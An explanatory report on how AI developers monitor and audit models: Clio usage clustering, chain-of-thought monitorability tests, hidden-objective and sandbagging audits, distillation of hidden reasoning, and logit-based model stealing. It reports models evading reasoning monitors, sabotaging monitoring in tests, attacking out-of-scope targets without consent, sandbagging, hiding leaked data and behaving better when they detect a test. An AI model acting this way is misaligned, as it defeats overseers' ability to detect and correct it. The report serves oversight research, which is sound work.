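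Monitoring "most settings" could still miss most conversations, because one setting may carry far more traffic than another. OpenAI had published a more detailed account three weeks earlier, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on that account, lists training, evaluations, internal use and part of external use as covered. Coverage is therefore more complete for OpenAI's own staff and systems than for the public.

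The depth of monitoring varies too. In the internal system, lightweight classifiers screen much of the traffic and pass suspect activity to more expensive reviewers. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of what the classifiers let through, NDTV Profit reported in *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If the classifiers miss the same kind of failure hundreds of times, the random sample will reveal it, but a single missed case has only a 5% chance of reaching the next reviewer.

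### How Clio turns conversations into clusters

Monitors mostly find what their designers thought to look for. Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to find patterns nobody had predicted in how people use its Claude models. A chain of models reads the conversations so that analysts don't have to (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

A user might give her name and address and ask for help with a complaint to her landlord about damp. In Clio, a model reads the conversation and answers set questions, such as what task the user wanted done. It is instructed to leave out private information, so its answer might be "write a complaint to a landlord about damp". Clio also records simple attributes, such as the number of turns. Tamkin and colleagues call all of these attributes facets.

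Another model converts the task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts all the conversations into a chosen number of clusters, placing each in the cluster whose average embedding is closest to its own. The damp complaint might end up in a cluster with several hundred other letters about rented homes.

Clio discards any cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. It checks accounts as well because one person might have a hundred conversations about the same illness. Tamkin and colleagues also count information as private if it identifies a small group, such as a 15-person business or a village of 100 people, so hiding individual names would not be enough.

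A larger model then writes a title and a short summary for each remaining cluster. It works from a random sample of the cluster's facets, with some from other clusters for contrast (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026, *CLIOPATRA*). A final model grades each summary for privacy from 1 (direct identifiers such as names) to 5 (general details only), and summaries that score 3 or more pass.

Clio arranges the surviving clusters in a hierarchy and draws them on a map. An analyst can start from "writing assistance" and work down to comedy scripts, or colour the map by the share of requests that Claude refused. The analyst can see the titles, summaries and statistics, but not the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run over 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

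### Clio's tests and its later use

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 conversations they had generated in several languages, with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can measure the main uses of a chatbot, but weaker evidence that it can measure unusual ones, because the test scored broad categories and real conversations may be less tidy than generated ones.

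The researchers also tracked private information through the system in an analysis of 5,000 real Claude.ai conversations and found none in the final clusters. Their case for privacy rests on several imperfect layers of protection and on Anthropic's own measurements of how well those layers worked together. They did not claim a mathematical guarantee, which is hard to give for free-text summaries.

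Anthropic used Clio to analyze a sample of one million conversations from individual Claude.ai accounts, and web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of them. Elder care came up unusually often in Japanese conversations. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected uses after product launches and around major world events, and to find topics on which its safety classifiers raised too many or too few alarms.

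In one case, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts using the free service to write spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned them. No single conversation would have shown the coordination. Because a cluster description alone isn't enough to ban an account, someone at Anthropic must have been able to trace the cluster to the accounts. That access is more intrusive than viewing the map of clusters.

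Researchers have since used Clio to study education, economic activity and health. Anthropic has renamed it Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 announced a pilot in which outside researchers ran studies on Claude usage data. Anthropic published the resulting cluster summaries and commissioned an outside privacy audit, whose testers could not re-identify any users.

Annamalai and colleagues dispute that this settles whether Clio protects users' privacy. They attacked a copy of Clio running on their own machines, not Anthropic's live service, using invented medical conversations mixed with real chats from a public dataset. By adding conversations of their own, they made the published summaries reveal private details from the invented patients' chats, and the model that grades summaries for privacy often failed to flag the leaks. Anthropic commented on the attack's feasibility, acknowledged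 the general risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access.

The dispute is partly about who counts as an attacker. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit left out people who know a study's design and could plant conversations in it, such as an outside researcher or an acquaintance of one. Wider access increases the number of such people. A minimum cluster size protects a user only if the other conversations come from other people, which counting accounts doesn't establish. Systems that add calibrated noise can give firmer guarantees but lose some detail.

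### What a size threshold hides

A provider might run a system like Clio every week and keep only clusters with at least 40 conversations from at least 20 accounts. These numbers are invented, but Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example of a minimum.

| Pattern | Conversations | Accounts | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions for online shops | 6,000 | 4,100 | A large cluster |
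| Spam from a network of accounts | 900 | 300 | A cluster |
| Spam from a small group | 900 | 12 | Nothing |
| Fake bank letters, week one | 35 | 30 | Nothing |
| Fake bank letters, week two | 48 | 41 | A new cluster |
| Disabling the safety cut-off on a water pump | 3 | 1 | Nothing |

The analyst can see that spam is a problem and how its volume compares with that of ordinary work. An equally busy group with only 12 accounts stays hidden, because the rule that protects a single patient's privacy also hides a small gang. The bank letters rose by about a third, but the map shows none until the second week, which could mislead the analyst about when they began.

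The table slightly overstates how visible the pump requests would be, because k-means puts every conversation in some cluster. Three odd requests would probably not form their own cluster, and might instead join 1,197 harmless ones under the title "repair industrial equipment". If the summarising model reads a random 50 of these 1,200, it has about a 12% chance of seeing at least one of the three. Even then, its summary would probably leave them out, because its task is to describe what the conversations in the cluster have in common.

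Colouring the map by monitor alerts would not help much. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, the cluster would have about 12 false alarms. Catching all three dangerous requests would raise the share of flagged conversations from 1% to 1.25%, an increase an analyst would reasonably ignore.

If the provider lowered the threshold to three conversations from one account, every analyst with access to the map would be reading a description of one person's activity. Finding a rare, serious case takes a monitor that checks each conversation and a reviewer with permission to open the ones it flags. Aggregates can help that reviewer by showing which topics the monitor handles badly.

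An aggregate also cannot show what happens in accounts outside its sample. Anthropic's 2024 study left out business customers, so an agent that sent a company's confidential tender to the wrong recipient would not have appeared in the results at any threshold.

### Deleting records or keeping them for investigators

The three pump requests might look unimportant until a pump failed two months later. An investigator would then want the full text, the dates and the account's other requests. Under a 30-day deletion rule, those records would be gone unless a monitor had flagged the account in time and the provider had kept them.

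In an August 2026 risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that mandatory 30-day retention of records would be unpopular and might lose it business, but called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". A company has little reason to risk losing business for show, although it also gains data that it can use to improve its defences.

OpenAI agrees about the danger. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. An honest administrator might ask any of these questions. OpenAI adds that an agent's misbehaviour can take time to show, for example when the agent keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

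One argument for deletion is that it protects the people in the records. Many hospitals, banks and law firms can't keep their promises to patients and clients if a supplier stores the text for a month. Stored text can leak, staff may be tempted to read it, and a court order can override the deletion date. Ansari observes that monitoring each query intrudes on users in a way that monitoring a training run does not, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. Of the 20 mechanisms Ansari rated for governing AI systems in use, 15 rely on technology already in commercial service, though the rating doesn't cover whether that technology would withstand a determined opponent.

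OpenAI's proposed solution is Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August 2026 and has since added to its API documentation. The conversations stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI the category and severity of any alert. OpenAI's staff cannot read the text, even when the software has flagged it. The customer receives the full alert and may share the text, for instance to appeal a suspension.

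This arrangement protects an honest customer well, but it works less well when the customer is the suspect, because the customer then holds the evidence. OpenAI can cut off the account, but without the customer's help it can't read the conversation to check whether the alert was right. It also limits searches for attacks that nobody has recognised yet. If a hundred firms had received the email that misdirected the bridge tender, OpenAI's staff could not search the firms' messages for the planted sentence and would have to ask each firm to look.

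If the software is accurate, automated signals may make it unnecessary to store a month of text to detect known patterns of misuse. The case for retention is stronger for unfamiliar attacks, because investigators discover only afterwards what they should have been looking for, and 30 days is a rather short time to discover it. Gomez and colleagues suggest holding flagged sessions for 90 days, which would give investigators longer without keeping everyone's conversations that long. However, records of an attack that no monitor had flagged would still be deleted after 30 days.

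## Raw chains of thought: hidden from users, open to monitors and evaluators

A user's own copy of a conversation doesn't include the raw chain of thought. OpenAI and Anthropic give users a summary instead. OpenAI runs monitors on the full text in many settings, a few outside evaluators read it during tests, and the public sees short excerpts.

### Who receives what

The fullest account of current practice is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes what users normally see, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does the same for Claude.

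| Audience | Access to the reasoning | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Users of OpenAI's models | A summary | 2026 |
| Users of Claude | A summary and an encrypted reference to the raw text | By September 2026 |
| OpenAI's monitors, inside the company | Full text whenever Astra uses tools, including in training and tests | By September 2026 |
| OpenAI's monitors, outside use | Full text whenever Astra uses tools | From 3 September 2026 |
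| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body | Raw text from its own tests of Astra | Reported 3 September 2026 |
| Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Full text for two days of a three-day test of Astra | Reported 3 September 2026 |
| Public | Excerpts in the system card, some of them abridged and redacted | 3 September 2026, with more added on 9 September |

Anthropic calls its encrypted reference a thinking signature. When the conversation continues, the customer's software sends the signature back, and Anthropic's servers use it to look up the raw text. The model can then build on its earlier reasoning without the customer reading it.

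Evaluators' access depends on what they agree with the developer. Transluce, a research lab, has a contract with OpenAI that gives it access to raw reasoning. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning but not that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 to check whether Astra was more aware of being tested than earlier models.

### Why the text helps an overseer

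The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, argues that models with standard architectures can't carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down. A harmful plan that requires long reasoning should therefore leave traces in the text, where a monitor can catch it before the model acts. Monitoring the text doesn't address harm that takes little reasoning, and the brief warns that very advanced models may learn to hide their intentions.

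An overseer can detect many severe kinds of misbehaviour without seeing the model's reasoning. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be incriminating enough on their own. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, is harder to detect this way because the model's wrong answers look just like those of a model that doesn't know the subject.

AISI's tests of Astra show how seeing a model's reasoning can change how an evaluator interprets its actions. AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets outside the challenge. It often asked the user for permission first (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some cases, its raw reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. An evaluator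 who saw only the actions might have concluded that Astra had mistaken an automated reply for consent.

A model's reasoning can also give grounds to doubt a reassuring result. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Anyone who saw only the labels would report a large improvement without knowing that, across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning included statements that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high setting of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly for this reason and partly because the testing period was so short.

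A chain of thought is not always faithful to the model's computation, but *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) argues that it doesn't have to be complete. For example, a model doing long multiplication may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that knows that fact can still follow the working. The paper therefore measures monitorability, which is whether a monitor can correctly judge some property of the model's behaviour from the evidence it sees.

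### How OpenAI measures monitorability

In OpenAI's evaluations, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. A grader supplies the correct answer. The tests are of three types:

- In an intervention test, the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint to the problem, and the monitor must say whether the change influenced the answer.
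- A process test uses problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires a certain theorem. The monitor must identify the steps the model took.
- An outcome-property test asks about some measurable feature of the result, for example whether the model cheated on a coding task.

OpenAI then varies what the monitor can see. One version gets the inputs and the chain of thought, another gets the inputs, actions and outputs but no reasoning, and a "full-context" version gets both the reasoning and the actions. OpenAI uses the full-context version to monitor Astra in practice.

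The score, called g-mean², is in its basic form the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that caught 80% of real cases and cleared 90% of innocent ones would score 0.72, and one that flagged everything would score zero.

Intervention tests need more care, because a model might have given the suggested answer without the hint. Suppose it gives that answer in 5 of 30 attempts without the hint and in 20 of 30 with it. The model would probably have given about five of those 20 answers anyway, so about three quarters of them are attributable to the hint. The metric takes this fraction into account, calculated as the difference between the two rates (0.5) divided by the rate with the hint (0.67).

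With so few attempts, chance alone can produce an apparent effect. Even if the hints did nothing, about half of the problems would seem to show a positive effect, and the monitor would be marked down for missing an influence that didn't exist. To avoid this, Guan and colleagues use 60% of the attempts to decide whether the effect is real, requiring it to exceed 1.96 standard errors, and score the monitor only on the other 40%.

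The correction removed one false alarm, an apparent decline in the monitor's ability to detect sandbagging during an earlier training run. The model had largely stopped responding to the prompt to sandbag, and after about step 600 there were too few real cases to report a score. OpenAI used the corrected method for Astra, so this error shouldn't explain Astra's results.

Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets and the scoring code in April 2026. They also added monitorability results to the system cards of several older models and said OpenAI would publish such results in future cards for as long as it relied on this kind of monitoring. Outsiders can run all of the released tests on a model whose reasoning they can read, but only the version that relies on actions and outputs on a model that shows them only summaries.

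### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Monitors that can read the reasoning still do substantially better in these tests than monitors that see only actions and outputs, but the advantage has shrunk. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths of reasoning. The full-context monitor also did worse on Astra than on Sol, and the action-only monitor did better.

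Most of the decline came from Astra more often producing short or empty chains of thought, which left out evidence that the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, much of the gap closed for the longer ones, but some differences remained. In one set of health questions, the researchers added a patient's opinion that shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that appeared independent of that opinion. On some impossible coding tasks, Astra described a cheat as ordinary code organisation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had more openly called it a way round the rules.

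The improvement in action-only monitoring is less encouraging than it sounds, because in one test Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol by being worse at hiding what it had done. Both models secretly passed on confidential sales figures, but GPT-5.6 Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could control its reasoning on request. Researchers paired each exam question with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. A low score is better, because a model that can't control its reasoning is probably less able to disguise it. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In a published example, Astra was told to think about anything except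 the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

For a more realistic test, OpenAI rebuilt parts of its own systems in isolation and told Astra to do a real coding job while secretly carrying out sabotage, such as switching off monitoring. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only the reasoning, but it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that read the full record. OpenAI's production monitoring system did less well because it sometimes didn't give the sabotage top priority, the level that pages the security team. For this kind of misconduct, an overseer should have the tool-call log as well as the reasoning.

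OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside text that seemed to be about something else. This limits the danger to tasks that Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, but the range of those tasks is growing. AISI's results suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without a chain of thought may have increased about tenfold.

The system card stresses that its findings rest largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The sabotage results do, but the decline in the ordinary tests occurred without that instruction. OpenAI says it released Astra because it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. In a simulation of 54,218 internal OpenAI coding tasks, 34 of Astra's responses were flagged for serious misconduct, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The difference persisted when OpenAI excluded cases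 in which either model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated. However, this check relies on the model writing down what it has noticed, and Astra has become less likely to do so.

Results for earlier models were more encouraging. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). In October 2025, the reasoning of several frontier models on difficult benchmarks scored highly. The method differs from OpenAI's, so the two sets of results don't form a trend. It also doesn't test models that are trying to evade a monitor.

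### Distillation by competitors

The developers withhold reasoning mainly because competitors could train their own models on it, a practice called distillation. OpenAI considers reasoning especially valuable to a competitor because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out. A model trained on this reasoning could also acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards.

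Much of the evidence of large-scale distillation concerns ordinary outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges and mostly wanted examples of coding and tool use. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which produces useful training text but not the original chain of thought. Only Moonshot, in a later phase, tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's actual reasoning. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs.

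According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved thinking signatures from Claude's responses, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn the signatures back into the full text of its reasoning. This is the clearest published case of competitors obtaining raw reasoning that a developer had hidden. Alibaba ran the largest campaign Anthropic had measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Its software added to each request a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic counts the result as chain of thought, though reasoning written out on request may differ from the hidden reasoning.

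The totals don't show how much raw reasoning the companies got. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, but that figure covers all of Moonshot's distillation activity. Xiaomi's roughly 400,000 exchanges mostly involved replaying its own customers' sessions through Claude to make better training data, which didn't require hidden reasoning. Anthropic is also the only source for most of these figures, and it has a commercial and political interest in the subject. In its February account, it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Still, it describes the methods in detail, and it says that other companies corroborated some of the February attributions.

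For a time, then, some competitors could read reasoning that was hidden from paying customers. Both companies report that they have since blocked most of this access. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% of attempts against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, adds that the system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases. These are the companies' own measurements, and attackers will presumably adapt.

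This evidence supports hiding reasoning from anonymous accounts that can send millions of requests, but is a weaker argument against showing a few thousand chains of thought to a named evaluator on the developer's own computers. But Anthropic says distillation can work with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so an evaluator's copies would still need protection.

### Harmful content and pressure to tidy the reasoning

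The other two reasons for secrecy depend on how developers train the reasoning. Guan and colleagues say OpenAI tries to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought. If a developer rewarded harmless-looking reasoning, the model might keep misbehaving but learn to leave the evidence out of its reasoning. But reasoning that developers haven't trained to be safe may contain things the model would never put in an answer. For example, a model deciding whether to refuse a question about a poison might write down the recipe, and users who could see the reasoning would get the recipe even if the model refused.

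A filter could deal with some of that, but it would make the displayed text incomplete. The Frontier Model Forum is more worried about how publication would affect developers. It declines to recommend that companies publish internal reasoning because they might come under pressure to "sanitize" it. A company whose model wrote something offensive or alarming would face bad publicity, and could respond quickly by training the model to write more politely.

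The concern is reasonable, but secrecy addresses it only indirectly. A developer could instead promise not to train on how the reasoning looks and let an outsider inspect its training records. Evaluators' reports also create some of the same pressure, since they can make embarrassing passages public. The forum allows exceptions to its advice, accepting that future research might favour rewarding good reasoning steps directly, even if this made monitoring harder.

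Astra also shows that hiding the text from users doesn't keep it informative. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet the model's control over its chain of thought grew during training. The company is still looking for the cause, but is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture were not responsible. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before writing anything. Several safety experts told the magazine that they feared the precedent more than the effect on Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

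### Can anyone check the summaries?

A user who receives only a summary cannot tell what it omits. In the case of the misdirected bridge tender, the business customer was to get a summary of the agent's reasoning. The raw text might have included "A message says Dana has a new address for automated assistants, so I will use that." An accurate but unhelpful summary would be "Found Dana's address and sent the file." The customer would then look for a mistake in its directory, with no hint that a stranger had planted an instruction. This could happen without anyone intending to deceive the customer, because a short summary has to leave things out.

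Access for selected evaluators answers part of this objection, because somebody outside the company can read the original and report bad news, as AISI did. But AISI and Apollo were studying how Astra behaved in their own simulations. Their findings in the system card don't address whether the summaries users receive are accurate, and a user can't ask either of them to review a disputed case. The developer also decides who gets access and for how long. Apollo had two days with the reasoning, which would be very little time to check summaries as well.

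An evaluator could test the summaries directly with fairly little data. A developer could draw 300 sessions at random from customers who had consented, and let the evaluator compare each summary with the raw text. If no summary left out anything important, the evaluator could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such summaries did. A language model could do a first pass, much as Emmons and colleagues used one to grade coverage. Three hundred chains of thought would be little use to a competitor. The evaluator could publish the error rate without quoting any of them, which would also limit the pressure to make the reasoning presentable.

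Users could learn from such a test how far to trust a typical summary, but to settle any one customer's dispute, somebody would have to open that particular record. Even with the raw text, an evaluator can't find an influence that the model never wrote down, like the patient's opinion in OpenAI's health questions. For this reason, OpenAI is looking into monitors that read activations.

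## Activations and log-probabilities: what they add to an audit and what they reveal

Researchers have tested whether access to activations and other internals helps an auditor by hiding something in a model and letting people or AI agents look for it.

### The auditing game of March 2025

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes the best-known of these tests. Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, rather than do what users wanted. They taught it 52 invented biases of these graders, such as giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. They then trained it to hide this objective if asked. Building the model took several months.

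In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective without knowing what the objective was. Three teams had the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three found it. The fourth could use the model only through an API and failed despite extensive efforts. Samuel Marks, a lead author, said such audits take human teams a few days.

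The result supports giving auditors more than queries, but it doesn't show which part of the extra access mattered. The successful teams had both the model's internals and its training data, and only one team had neither. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), Anthropic's researchers later replayed the game with AI agents as the auditors. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and a system that pooled many agents' findings found it in 42%. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools, which translate internals into something a person can read, were both key to winning. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may overstate the agents' ability.

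One technique that worked in the original game didn't require access to the model's internals. The model had learned not to reveal its objective when writing as the assistant, so the researchers made it write the user's next message instead, and these messages sometimes revealed the objective. An auditor needs control over the format of the conversation to do this, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide.

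### Later comparisons of black-box and white-box tools

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model answered questions as though it knew the user's gender but said it didn't. A smaller model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret using different tools.

The most effective technique was prefilling, where the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and lets the model continue. White-box tools also helped, but less. They included the logit lens, which shows the word the model would predict if its computation stopped at a middle layer, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that a person can label.

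In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained it not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could name ten suspected behaviours at the end of each run, and succeeded if any of them was right.

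| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's turn, or completing raw text, with the agent devising the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model devising many inputs | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's turn, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Completing raw text, with the same help | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

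White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. In one case, the agent working alone detected a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It detected the bias in 8 runs with sparse autoencoders and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, but in 15 with prefilling with a helper model.

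The agent was part of the problem. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoders pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A skilled person might have made better use of the clue. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave unusually clear traces in the activations, making their models easier to audit than real ones.

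*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder test for human auditors. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on some tasks. A blue team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three honest models. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance.

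Unlike the black-box methods, the probes detected deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. However, the probes also reacted to harmless quirks that the red team had planted, such as double negatives. Training was the most effective method. A single correct example of a task restored the sandbaggers' full performance on it, but sometimes improved honest models as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The scores are only a rough guide because there was just one blue team. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might, and a model that learned to underperform by accident could be easier to catch.

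These experiments suggest that a developer could considerably improve an outside audit without sharing any activations. It could let the auditor control the format of the conversation, which exposes no internals, and offer training-data searches and supervised fine-tuning. Activations should matter most when a model recognises something but doesn't write it down.

### Models that recognise a test

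The most worrying thing a model can recognise without saying so is that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that this makes white-box access necessary. Models can sometimes tell a test from real use and behave better in the test. An evaluator who reads the chain of thought catches this only if the model mentions it, and more capable models will probably be better at concealing it. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to assume that awareness of testing affects every black-box result.

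In a transcript published by Anthropic, a model whose stated hidden goal was to sabotage the company received a suspicious request to deploy software. It reasoned that if this was a test, refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later, so it refused. The model wrote this reasoning down, but an auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

Apollo's best evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour comes from an experiment with OpenAI on the older model o3. When the researchers removed statements about being tested from the model's reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such statements, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning directly, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation. The experiment required permission to edit the chain of thought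 but did not require access to activations.

The evidence for activations comes from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Using probes and a tool that puts activations into words, Anthropic found unspoken awareness of testing in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned being tested in 0.8%. Nobody knows the true rate, so some of the additional cases could be false alarms like those in Taylor and colleagues' game. A model might also notice that a situation looks artificial without acting differently.

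Anthropic addressed that second possibility by steering, which means altering activations while the model runs. In Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased when Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested. Steering can also mislead evaluators. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. An evaluator would need a comparison, such as equally strong steering in an unrelated direction.

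Apollo also argues that training can suppress a model's outputs more easily than its activations. Taylor and colleagues' results support this only in part, since their red team used planted quirks to confuse the probes. Apollo tests models for the frontier companies and would receive the access it asks for, so it has an interest in the outcome.

The evidence shows that reading a model's text can miss its awareness of being tested, but it doesn't yet show that outsiders with access to activations reach more accurate verdicts. Apollo's most convincing request is for access equivalent to the developer's. If a developer's safety claim relies on steering or probes, an outsider can't check the claim without that access, however well white-box tools perform on average. For other questions, records of real use partly avoid the problem of test awareness because the model isn't being tested, although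 the records an evaluator gets may not include a rare failure.

### How log-probabilities disclose a model's structure

Log-probabilities can give away a model's structure because of the last step in its computation. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, so that it condenses the text so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*. To score every possible next token, it multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights, *W*, with 50,000 rows and 4,096 columns:

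*z = Wh*

The result, *z*, is a list of 50,000 raw scores, or logits. The multiplication amounts to scaling each column of *W* by one entry of *h* and adding the columns together:

*z = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆*

Whatever the prompt, the output is a mixture of the same 4,096 columns. The 50,000 scores can't vary independently.

The same thing happens in a toy model with three tokens and a hidden size of two. If the columns of *W* are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the third score always equals the sum of the other two. An outsider who doesn't know *W* might collect the outputs (2, 3, 5) and (1, 4, 5). Every later output will be a weighted sum of these two. For example, (3, 7, 10) is their sum. Since two outputs are enough to produce all the others, the hidden size must be two.

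For the larger model, the outsider might collect 5,000 outputs from random prompts. The first 4,096 will almost certainly be linearly independent, and every later one will be a weighted sum of them. The number of independent outputs, called the rank, therefore equals the model's hidden size. Because real outputs contain rounding errors, the outsider estimates the rank by calculating singular values, which measure how far the data spread in each direction, and looking for a sharp drop, which here comes after the 4,096th value.

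APIs that share scores usually return log-probabilities, which are the logits minus a constant that differs from one response to the next. The outsider can remove the constant by subtracting each response's average score from its scores. Slightly more than 4,096 of the 50,000 scores are enough, provided they are for the same tokens each time.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this to commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The APIs of the time returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but customers could add a bias to tokens of their choice. The researchers could reconstruct the full list of log-probabilities by pushing different tokens to the top in repeated queries.

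"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, apart from an unknown linear transformation. It showed that their hidden sizes were 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers also found the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its whole final matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had agreed beforehand to let them extract its models' parameters, and they deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive.

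In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found a similar method and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden size at about 4,096. They regard the leak as partly useful because the set of outputs a model can produce identifies it, so customers could detect an unannounced update or check which model a provider was running. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) showed that a closer analysis of the outputs can also reveal a bottleneck in the layer below.

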